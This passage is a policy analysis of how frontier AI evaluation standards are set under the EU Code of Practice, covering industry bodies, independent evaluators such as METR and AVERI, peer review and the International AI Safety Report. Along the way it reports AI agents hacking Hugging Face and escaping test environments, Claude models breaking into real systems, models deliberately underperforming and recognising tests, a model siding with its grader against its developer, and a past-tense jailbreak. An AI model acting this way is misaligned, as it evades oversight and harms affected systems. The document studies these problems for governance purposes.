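A model that turned a computing student into a capable hacker, but still needed the student's guidance, might cross Amazon's threshold without crossing Meta's. The choice of benchmarks varies even more. Seven of the nine benchmarks appear in only one company's reports, and none appears in the reports of more than three. Only six of the 15 possible pairs of companies share a benchmark. The list is incomplete and leaves out private tests, so the real overlap may be greater.

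The two shared benchmarks also quickly became too easy. By June 2026, as Meserole told Congress, Anthropic's Claude Mythos had completed every task in Cybench and scored 93% on SWE-bench Verified. If the members had made these two benchmarks their common standard in February, that standard would have been nearly useless for evaluating the strongest models within four months.

The clearest step towards a common method came in November 2026. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a way to score how serious a successful jailbreak is. Assessors consider how much dangerous ability the jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, likens the method to CVSS, a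 scoring system that security teams use for software flaws.

A common scale would help the AI Office compare providers' tests of their safeguards, but it would cover only the jailbreaks they find. A company that searches for two days could report milder jailbreaks than one that searches for two months, even if its model is less secure. The Forum has not yet established whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores. It is accepting public comments until 21 December. The announcement includes endorsements of the method from executives at five members, but no statement from Meta.

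### Industry consensus in the EU and California

The legal weight of such an agreement depends on the jurisdiction. In California, a 2025 law, SB 53, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law thus recognises industry consensus as a source of guidance alongside formal standards, though it does not require a company to adopt any particular practice. Consensus is likely to be the more important of the two, since there are hardly any formal standards for testing dangerous capabilities.

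SB 53 does not specify how many companies must agree, or how to establish that they do. The Forum's publications are the obvious place to look for evidence of agreement. If the six members described a benchmark as accepted practice, each could cite that agreement in its California framework, and a critic would have to explain why the companies' shared judgement was wrong.

The EU gives the industry less authority, because the Code sets the state of the art above what providers accept as best practice. The AI Office could treat the same agreement as proof of best practice and still conclude that the benchmark was too easy. Industry consensus is most useful there as evidence that a method is feasible, since a provider could hardly argue that a test was impossible if most of its competitors were already running it.

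Meta declined to sign the Code, but it is one of the providers whose acceptance determines what counts as best practice under the Code.

### What the developers know

The companies' strongest claim to authority is that they can study models that nobody else can. They can test a model repeatedly during training, while an outsider usually sees it shortly before release or afterwards. Their evaluators can ask the people who trained it which techniques bring out its abilities, and can have it trained further to remove refusals. They also have the computing power to run large tests, which matters because performance on cyber tasks keeps rising as testers use more of it.

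Outsiders struggle even to repeat the companies' tests. The Frontier Model Forum explains that replication may require a nearly identical version of the model and a full record of the original procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. Companies may refuse to share these for security or commercial reasons.

Developers have also created many of the methods. OpenAI worked with outside researchers on SWE-bench Verified, a more reliable version of an academic benchmark, and Meta created the CyberSecEval series. But academics wrote Cybench and CyberGym, and METR devised the time-horizon test. Developers know more than anyone else about their own models, but they aren't necessarily the best judges of which test measures a danger most accurately, particularly in fields such as virology, where they often rely on outside experts.

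Some of their knowledge stays within the group. In March 2025, the six members signed an agreement to share information about jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that they have used it to develop private evaluation datasets and guidance on how models should answer questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. There are good reasons not to publish working jailbreaks, but researchers outside these companies may therefore never have seen the most advanced methods, and the AI Office would have to request them from a member.

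### Who pays for a stricter test

A company that helps set the required level of testing also pays for the computing, the experts and any release delay needed to meet it, but most of the benefit goes to people who might otherwise be harmed.

Suppose a stricter test costs a company $10 million and reduces the chance of a disaster by 1 in 1,000. The disaster would cost the company $5 billion and everyone else $100 billion. The expected benefit to the company is 0.001 × $5 billion, or $5 million, so the test is a bad investment for the company. The expected benefit to society, including the company, is $105 million, more than ten times the cost. Even if the company's experts were completely honest about the science, its managers could still prefer a standard that left the test out.

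Uncertainty in evaluation leaves room for this preference. For instance, nobody knows exactly how much an attacker could spend, so a company can save on testing by choosing a low estimate. The Code also gives companies a reason not to accept a demanding method as best practice, since doing so could push the state of the art above that method. A cautious lawyer might advise providers to call the method "emerging" for as long as possible.

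Bias can also lead large companies to support expensive tests because smaller competitors cannot afford them, or to favour tests that they have already built the software to run. A standard written by the largest developers could therefore be too weak against some risks and needlessly expensive for others.

It is hard to establish whether this has affected the Forum's guidance. Its optional wording could reflect either companies' desire to avoid commitments or scientists' honest caution in a young field. The Forum openly discusses the weaknesses of its members' methods, including saturated benchmarks and the lack of an agreed meaning for "significant" help to an attacker. Past behaviour gives more reason for concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study in which companies had kept their earlier voluntary promises inconsistently. They did best on measures such as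 watermarking and worst on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model), which is probably more expensive.

The Forum has a policy against lobbying, but it can influence public rules by submitting comments to US agencies. Its *Publications* page lists these comments, including one from September 2025 on NIST's outline for a testing standard. If NIST's text later passes through the international committees into a European standard, the industry will have helped shape it at the first stage. Commenting is legitimate, and officials need to know what is practical, but few charities or universities can take part at every stage.

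### Limits from competition law

EU competition law prohibits agreements between companies, and decisions by their associations, that restrict competition (Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union). In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

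That case has a close parallel in AI evaluation. Developers may generally discuss which tests work and publish a recommended minimum, but if they agreed that nobody would test more strictly than that, they would risk a similar fine. The law therefore offers some protection against a secret pact to keep the state of the art low.

It may also discourage agreements that would improve safety. If all six members promised to delay any model that failed a certain test, customers would have fewer new products to choose from, and the companies would need to show that the benefits justified the restriction. Under the Commission's guidelines, an agreement on standards is normally safe if participation is open, the procedure is transparent, companies can obtain the standard on fair terms and nobody has to follow it. The Forum's guidance is public and voluntary, but its membership is closed. An agreement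 that doesn't meet these conditions needs closer legal analysis, but it is not automatically illegal.

This uncertainty affects even information sharing. The Forum designed its sharing agreement to comply with US antitrust (competition) law, and Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on which security information companies may share. A public authority could avoid much of the problem by setting the requirement itself after hearing from each company.

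### Rivals as judges of each other's tests

Developers can argue that competition already limits the conflict of interest. A rival has the skill to recognise a weak evaluation, the computing power to repeat it on a public model, and a commercial reason to expose it. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published results from tests of each other's models, and each relaxed some of its own safeguards for the tests. Few outside organisations could have done the same work as quickly.

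Rivalry between developers helps more with checking whether one company meets a standard than with deciding how high the standard should be. OpenAI gains if customers learn that Anthropic's tests are poor, and vice versa, but both save money if everyone accepts a cheaper test. Companies that depend on each other's cooperation may also hesitate to publish harsh criticism, and a rival's criticism may be self-serving.

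The AI Office could still use what rivals know by asking each provider separately which of its competitors' published methods reveal abilities that its own tests miss. It could then have the Scientific Panel check the answers. The companies would not have to agree on anything, and a provider that defended an outdated test would know that its competitors were answering the same question.

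## Independent evaluation organisations

Independent evaluators such as METR can test a developer's model and have no rival product to promote. The Code of Practice normally requires providers to bring in such evaluators before they release a model with systemic risk. No law authorises these organisations to define the state of the art, but a provider that engages one usually has its model tested by that organisation's method.

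### What the Code asks for

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires providers to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to the provider's own tests. This requirement applies to the full assessment before release. Measure 1.2, in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code, exempts the lighter checks that providers run during development.

A provider can go ahead without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is similar to one already found safe, which it can show partly with the light-weight benchmarks described earlier. The second is when it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must treat the missing tests as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

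Qualified evaluators know the risk in question, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. The provider has to give them enough access, information and time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The provider may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions or the model's answers without their permission.

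The Code does not specify which tests these evaluators must run. Few could build a new test in 20 days, so they use the tasks, software and scoring rules they already have. A provider that wants to show a trend then has to use the same test on its next model, and customers and journalists ask its competitors for their results on it. A method can therefore become the norm before any public body has compared it with the alternatives.

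Evaluators also influence what people think needs testing. In July 2026 Apollo Research, a London evaluation organisation, argued that outsiders should examine training runs as well as finished models, because a model may learn to hide bad behaviour before anyone outside tests it. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes an experiment in which Apollo compared versions of an OpenAI model from different points in a training run. In one scenario, a late version sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. Apollo's proposal may well be the next advance in evaluation, but it depends on developers giving outsiders access to their training records.

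### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The argument had eight main claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed.

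In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That reason weakens as models become more capable, and Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training gave the reviewers much less reassurance.

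They were more critical of the evidence, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubting that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

This criticism would be useful to the AI Office because Article 55 is about the provider's method. A provider can be right that its model is safe and still have used a method that would have missed a danger if there had been one. However, METR could not make Anthropic change its method. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review, though it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

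Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, which the October reviewers had not had. METR published the first results on 5 November in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk from July's models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

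The table compares these engagements with a quicker one from September, which METR (2026) carried out before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1.

| METR's work | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, and 10 business days of access for METR's own tests | Could review and edit it |
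| Misalignment review, 20 October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but removed nothing |
| AI research assessment, 5 November | Extensive non-public data | Could redact it, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The 10 days in September were half what the Code suggests, although the test was not necessarily meant to satisfy the Code. The bigger difficulty is the redacted evidence in the last row. Anthropic said it removed the evidence to avoid helping other developers, and METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that METR had good evidence, but they cannot examine most of it.

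Cotra (2026), who has investigated incidents for METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to escape human control. Outside scientists could then reach their own conclusions and tell a good investigation from one that favours the developer. Deeper access gives an evaluator a better basis for its judgement, but other experts have less reason to defer to that judgement if the developer withholds the evidence from them.

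### The rise of the time horizon

METR's time-horizon test became widely used without any official approval. OpenAI included METR's assessment in its published report on GPT-5, and the UK AI Security Institute has estimated time horizons for cyber tasks. Critics also helped spread the measure. Fithian and Naam dispute what the figures mean, but both start from METR's data or chart, as do many forecasts of AI progress.

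Time horizons appeal partly because they are easy to understand. A minister can picture a task that would take a skilled person two hours, but would learn little from a benchmark score of 80%. METR also published enough data for others to recalculate the results. A European regulator looking for a standardised measure of autonomy would probably consider time horizons first, although the Commission has never compared them with rival measures.

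METR has been unusually open about when the measure stops working. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities, and concluded that it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. In November, Kinniment and colleagues warned that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and on coding and optimisation they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

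Timing people on 32-hour tasks is already expensive, which makes the problem worse. At the latest growth rate, 27 hours would become 270 within a year, or almost seven working weeks. Human times are also a poor measure once the model outperforms the person.

METR has been adding other kinds of evidence. Its June progress report describes eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. METR (2026) also cites MirrorCode, a benchmark it created with the research group Epoch AI, in which agents must recreate a complex program in a different language without seeing its source code. Agents can already complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks.

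An open-ended challenge is harder for models to outgrow than a set of questions, but grading it takes more judgement, and two graders may disagree. METR could also rely more on what developers tell it, as it did for Mythos 5.1. This is sensible when tests no longer give clear answers, but it makes an independent evaluator more dependent on the developer as models improve.

### Testing a model without seeing it

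An evaluator normally tests a private model by sending it questions through the developer's own systems, where the developer could read them and train its next model on them. Suppose a model responds safely to 70% of new prompts, but has learned the right response to 40% of the prompts in a test. Its score would be

0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 70% = 82%

and nobody outside would know that 12 points came from the leak. The developer could prevent this by handing over the model's weights, but it would then risk losing its most valuable secret.

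The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tried a way round this in the summer of 2026. It tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused safety prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. In *Double Blind Evals* (2026), Andrew Trask of the non-profit OpenMined and 29 co-authors explain the technique. It depends on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, its PySyft software managed the submissions, approvals and running of the test. The design works as follows:

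1. The developer submits the code that runs the model, and the evaluator submits the code for the test. Each may hide the parts that contain trade secrets, but hidden code can use only approved functions that have no route to the network.
2. Both sides approve the code. The enclave will not run without both approvals.
3. The hardware issues a signed record of the code it has loaded, known as an attestation, so that neither side can secretly swap in something else.
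4. The weights and the prompts enter the enclave in encrypted form, and the model answers the prompts there.
5. The results go only to whoever the two sides agreed on beforehand. In this case AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, and then gave Google a confidential report.

The evaluation kept the questions hidden from Google and the model's weights hidden from AVERI. Google DeepMind's researchers expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments, because their questions may be dangerous or secret (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second evaluation of the same model with its own private prompts.

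The technique physically prevents providers from analysing an evaluator's questions without permission. The Code already forbids this, but evaluators usually have no way to check. The technique could also help with private benchmarks such as NIST's PortBench, because a second institute could run one on an unreleased model without exposing the questions to the model's developer.

The pilot left AVERI partly dependent on Google. Adapting Gemini to run entirely on open code proved too much work, so AVERI accepted some Google code that it could not inspect. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation, so Google remained one of the parties AVERI had to trust. The pilot used a small, cheap 2025 model that fitted on a single chip. The largest models need clusters of chips, which the team plans to try next. MINT Research reports that encryption adds less than 5% to the computing,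 and that the main expense is legal agreements and code review.

Hardware cannot remove every kind of dependence. Google had to agree to the test, and the public never saw a safety score. The enclave also does not improve the questions, and keeping them secret makes a weak test's flaws harder for other researchers to find.

### The AI Office's scoring system

The Code does not say who decides whether an evaluator is "adequately qualified". The AI Office began to address this in June 2026, when its *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the requirements for external evaluators. The Office selected 20 organisations for their experience of high-quality evaluations or their record of influential work on governance, and 19 of them took part in the online meeting on 15 July.

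The Office presented a proposal to score evaluators on qualification and independence. The European Commission's report of 21 October, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, gives its main criteria. Evaluators should know the field in which the risk arises, such as biology or cybersecurity, and be able to test models for that risk. They should also be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence.

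Participants generally liked the proposal but raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifications to the scoring and commented on how the Office should score financial and management independence. The Office replied at the meeting and in the report, and described its views as provisional.

Financial independence is difficult to score. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but it accepts free computing credits from six firms, including Google DeepMind, whose model it tested. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers. Counting credits as financial dependence would penalise AVERI for accepting something that many small evaluators need to run large tests, but if credits are ignored, a developer could reward a friendly evaluator with credits worth far more than a fee.

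The ranking of evaluators also depends on how much weight each criterion gets. Suppose one evaluator scores 9 out of 10 for expertise and 5 for independence, and another scores 6 and 8. With equal weights, both average 7. If expertise counts for 60%, the first ranks higher, by 7.4 to 6.8. If independence counts for 60%, the second ranks higher, by 7.2 to 6.6. A minimum score for independence could exclude the first evaluator, however good its tests are.

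Choosing an evaluator often means choosing a method. An organisation that measures how much a model helps novices in a laboratory will assess biological risk differently from one that relies on multiple-choice questions. If the Office recognised only the first, laboratory studies would become the expected method even though no one had declared them state of the art. Awarding points for a long record would also favour familiar methods, because the inventors of a new test may not have a record yet. The Office could reduce this effect by publishing the reasons for its scores and letting newcomers qualify through a trial evaluation.

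The Code excuses providers that cannot find a qualified evaluator, so requiring evaluators to meet a high score could lead to fewer outside tests. There are few qualified evaluators, and several leading figures in the field hold more than one role. Miles Brundage, for example, runs AVERI and sits on the Scientific Panel. If the Office asked the Panel for advice on accreditation, Brundage and the members from METR and Apollo would need to recuse themselves.

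### Access without a mandate

Evaluators can work much faster than a standards committee. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR's investigators agreed the scope of an independent inquiry on 29 July. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the agents had communicated, and published their account on 26 August. But the scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, which a regulator might most want to know.

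Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence and staff to be a meaningful check, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that accountants with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports similar doubts among White House officials and AI executives. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended.

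METR's published work counts against the strongest version of this charge. Besides the October criticism, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) had concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to publish two such criticisms. The complaint about revocable access is harder to answer, because a developer can invite a different evaluator next time without censoring anyone.

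Independence does not guarantee competence. Anthropic found that four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems all came from cyber evaluations built by the same outside partner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models were told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models in March and probed its systems in May, although it believes they obtained no sensitive information.

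Some lawmakers have started to give outside assessors a public role. From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. The developers will still be the auditors' customers. Brundage has suggested that the industry could pay into a common fund, or that companies could pay for an audit without choosing the auditor.

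The EU could go further with powers it already has. If the Commission appointed METR or AVERI as experts for an evaluation under Article 92, the evaluator would have public money and access that the provider could not withdraw. The evaluator would also have to meet requirements that the July workshop expressly left out, since the Office's scoring system covers only evaluators that providers choose.

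## Peer-reviewed research and the International AI Safety Report

Many evaluation methods first appear in scientific papers, and other researchers check a large share of these papers before publication. This peer review does not depend on any one company or government. But reviewers judge each paper separately, and nobody combines their thousands of verdicts into a list of the best methods. The *International AI Safety Report*, a yearly review of the evidence on advanced AI, comes closest to doing so.

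### What reviewers can check

A journal or conference sends each submitted paper to a few experts, who are usually unpaid. They judge whether the method suits the question, whether the results support the conclusions and whether the paper adds anything new. They can ask for more experiments or recommend rejection.

Reviewers work mostly from the text and rarely rerun an evaluation, which can take more time and computing power than a volunteer has. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on specialised chips to run 56 benchmarks on 53 models. A reviewer would notice that a study had no control group, but probably not that a bug in the scoring program had marked correct answers as wrong. Reviewers usually cannot test unreleased models at all.

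Reviewers also decide only whether a paper deserves publication, and a conference can accept two papers whose methods contradict each other. Reviewers do not reassess a paper when its method becomes outdated. For example, Cybench is still a peer-reviewed benchmark, although Claude Mythos has completed every task in it.

### What the Code takes from peer review

The Code of Practice mentions peer review in two places, each time as one option among several. Evaluations must be reproducible, meaning that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. According to the glossary in the Future of Life Institute's edition, a provider may show this through successful peer review or reproduction by independent third parties. The provider can also securely give the AI Office enough data, code and documentation, or use public interfaces, standards and tools. Peer review is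 probably the weakest of these as evidence, since reviewers seldom try to reproduce results.

Under the Code, peer-reviewed work is also one sign that an evaluation team is qualified, though practical experience can take its place. This is sensible, because someone who has spent years building tests at an AI institute may have had little reason to submit them to a journal.

Passing peer review does not make a method state of the art under either provision. The AI Office could treat publication as a sign that competent people found no obvious fault, but it would still have to look at the method itself.

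### The quality of published benchmarks

The largest check of work that has passed peer review concerns construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it claims to measure. For example, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators tends to use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on it and still fail with larger numbers, so a high score would be weak evidence of general mathematical ability.

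*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The papers came from a pool of 46,114 published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced the pool to 2,189, an AI model screened out most of those, and 29 experts read the rest and made the final selection. The experts recorded how each paper defined its subject, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

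Almost all the papers had a weakness in at least one of these areas. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity. To compare results, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The other 84% passed peer review without them, although the Code lists measuring statistical significance as one way to show that an evaluation is sound.

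These percentages are approximate because the experts did not always agree. When two of them read the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The scale works as follows, where *k* is the number of possible answers to a question:

score = (observed agreement − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

For a yes-or-no question, a score of 0.524 means the two experts gave the same answer about 76% of the time. The review covers benchmarks of every kind, and only 8% were about alignment, so tests for dangerous abilities could be better or worse than the average.

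Desai and colleagues followed this up by looking at results instead of papers. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models in a similar order, and benchmarks that measure different things should agree less. The researchers dropped eight of their 56 benchmarks, either because the scores hardly separated the models or because small formatting differences distorted them. They then compared the rankings on the other 48.

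Safety benchmarks did badly. Those meant to measure refusals, bias or the detection of unsafe content often had correlations close to zero, or negative, with others on the same subject. BBQ, a popular test of social bias, is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model. One of its questions describes a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model that picks the man may be biased, or it may just reason poorly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, with a difference in average correlation of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

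The grading method also had a large effect on whether benchmarks agreed. Two benchmarks that both used an AI model as the grader tended to agree, and sharing this method predicted agreement better than being meant to measure the same concept.

Weak correlations do not prove that the tests are bad, because a concept such as bias may have several unrelated parts. The study also left out tests that involve several rounds of interaction or need human graders, so it provides little evidence about agents or laboratory experiments with novices. But the weak correlations are a problem for a regulator, because a provider could choose the peer-reviewed refusal test on which its model looks safest and cite a respectable paper in support.

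There is less evidence on tests of agents, and it is not encouraging. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), a small pilot audit, scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their own evaluations. Agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for older kinds of benchmark. None of the agent papers fully specified its test environment, mainly because they referred to software packages whose contents can change while the name stays the same. A team that downloads such a package a year later may unknowingly run a different test.

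### Old models in new papers

Two influential benchmarks show how long publication takes even when it goes smoothly. SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real software problems, appeared as a preprint (a paper released before peer review) on 10 October 2023. ICLR, the conference that accepted it, opened almost seven months later, on 7 May 2024. The best model in the preprint, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. Claude 2 was still available in May, but Anthropic had released Claude 3 in March, and in April some of the same researchers had reached about 12% by giving GPT-4 Turbo better tools. Cybench took just over eight months, from its preprint on 15 August 2024 to the opening of the next ICLR on 24 April 2025. Two of the models it tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were still in use by then, but Anthropic had already released Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

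Journals are slower. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined 1,845 publications, many of them in medicine, that compared language models, and calculated how old the newest model in each was when the paper appeared online.

| Year of publication | Median model age in journal articles | Median model age in preprints |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 261 days | 142 days |
| 2024 | 504 days | 226 days |
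| 2025 | 564 days | 307 days |
| 2026 (to 28 November) | 569 days | 228 days |

In 2026, 97% of the publications appeared after the developer had released a successor to the newest model tested. Faster peer review would only partly reduce this lag. Among the 545 journal articles with usable dates, the median time from submission to publication was 137 days, but the typical model was already 299 days old at submission.

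Researchers' choice of models is part of the explanation. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analysed 11,628 medical records from 2023 to mid-2026. The average time between a model's release and a published study of it grew from about 4 months to 18. Randomised trials, the most rigorous design, tested the oldest models, with a median age of 21 months against 3 months for preprints. However, 62% of the trials used a model family that the developer no longer updated. Among studies of families still under development, trials were no further behind than other designs, although this group included only 22 trials.

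This matters for frontier evaluation because a randomised trial is also the best way to measure how much a model helps a novice. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that researchers could name the newest available model when they register a trial, or design the trial so that they can replace the model. The second option would suit a regulator because the procedure could go through peer review once, and evaluators could then repeat it with each new model.

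Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured the gap in capability instead of time. They identified 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding, and compared the models with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind on an index from Epoch AI, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers did not say when the tests took place, so the researchers usually assumed a date 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a date and whose models they could score, the gap was only 3.52 points, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its size.

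Missing details may be a bigger problem than old models. Gringras and Salahshoor could read the full text of about a quarter of the papers. Of those that tested models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21% stated whether it was on. Readers of the others cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model or the researchers' setup.

A paper about an old model can still contain an excellent method, because methods often stay useful longer than results. But someone has to try the method on a current model to find out whether it still works.

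### Preprints and public replication

Preprints remove the wait for reviewers and let researchers respond to each other quickly. Gringras and Salahshoor first posted their study on 5 May 2026. Bin Tareaf and colleagues posted theirs on 10 September, and before the end of that month Gringras and Salahshoor released a new version comparing the two studies. In a journal, this exchange could easily have taken a year.

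But anyone can post a preprint, including a provider that wants a scientific-looking source for a convenient method. Readers have to review it themselves, and many lack the time or the knowledge. Researchers can make this easier by registering their plans in advance, as Gringras and Salahshoor did. Outsiders can then see which analyses the authors planned and which they added or dropped after seeing the data.

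Public replication is a stronger check than a preprint or ordinary peer review, because a second team gets the result itself. Fithian could test METR's assumptions because METR had released its data. Desai and colleagues have published every model's answers and scores, so anyone who develops a new safety benchmark can run it on some of the same models and see whether the results agree with those of existing tests. This costs far less than repeating the whole study and takes no longer than running the new benchmark.

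Replication requires access to the model and enough computing power, and it can expose the test questions to developers. Balloccu and colleagues, cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, audited 255 studies and found that researchers had revealed roughly 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models under test within a year.

For most published methods, the AI Office could reasonably give more weight to a successful replication on a current model than to acceptance by a journal. Journals and conferences don't follow a method after publishing it, so the Office would need staff who follow the literature closely enough to notice replications. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter warned in 2025 that nobody at the Office was assigned to watch frontier developments, and they recommended a foresight unit staffed by people with strong technical records.

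### How the International AI Safety Report turns papers into a judgement

The *International AI Safety Report* gathers much of this research. Governments asked for it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in February 2026. The team also published two shorter updates in October and November 2025.

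A team of more than 30 people writes the report, led by Yoshua Bengio as chair. Outside specialists comment on early drafts of the chapters. A complete draft then goes to three groups:

- An Expert Advisory Panel, with representatives nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They include the EU, the OECD and the United Nations, as well as China and India. The report's list of nominating countries does not name the United States.
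- Senior advisers, who are leading researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.
- Reviewers from civil society and industry. The 18 companies include five of the Frontier Model Forum's six members, all except Amazon.

The writers decide which comments to accept. The governments' nominees give only technical feedback, so no country can veto a finding. This makes the report more independent than a text that diplomats negotiate line by line, but it also means no government has promised to accept its findings.

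The 2026 edition concludes that current evaluation methods produce "unreliable assessments" of what models can do and how they tend to behave, and that poor benchmarks are only part of the reason. Models can deliberately underperform, and they increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A good score may also fail to predict behaviour after release. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models trained to sound warmer made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet their benchmark scores barely changed. Testers also cannot foresee every failure. For example, researchers have got past a model's refusals by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

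Such findings could have some legal effect in Europe. Once most of the leading developers have reviewed a report warning that models find shortcuts in multiple-choice tests, a provider would struggle to argue that it could not have known about the problem. The AI Office could ask what the provider did about it.

The report is much less useful for deciding which method a provider should have used. It describes practices such as audits, red-teaming (acting as an attacker to find weaknesses) and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), but lists them alphabetically as examples. It does not rank them or set a minimum for any. This is partly because the report is meant to give governments a shared understanding of the science, and it makes no policy recommendations. Governments that disagree about regulation can support a description of the evidence more easily than a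 demand for particular rules. The writers would also have good reason to hesitate before calling a test the best available for cyber risk, because under Article 55 that scientific statement could decide whether a company had broken the law.

A yearly cycle is also slow for this field. The 2026 edition appeared five months before OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment, so it could not cover what that failure meant for testing. Short updates help, and a future one could compare evaluation methods for a single risk if the governments behind the report wanted that.

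### The same people in several bodies

Besides chairing the report, Bengio co-chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, sits on the Scientific Panel and advises the UK AI Security Institute. He is the most prominent example of the overlapping roles found throughout the field.

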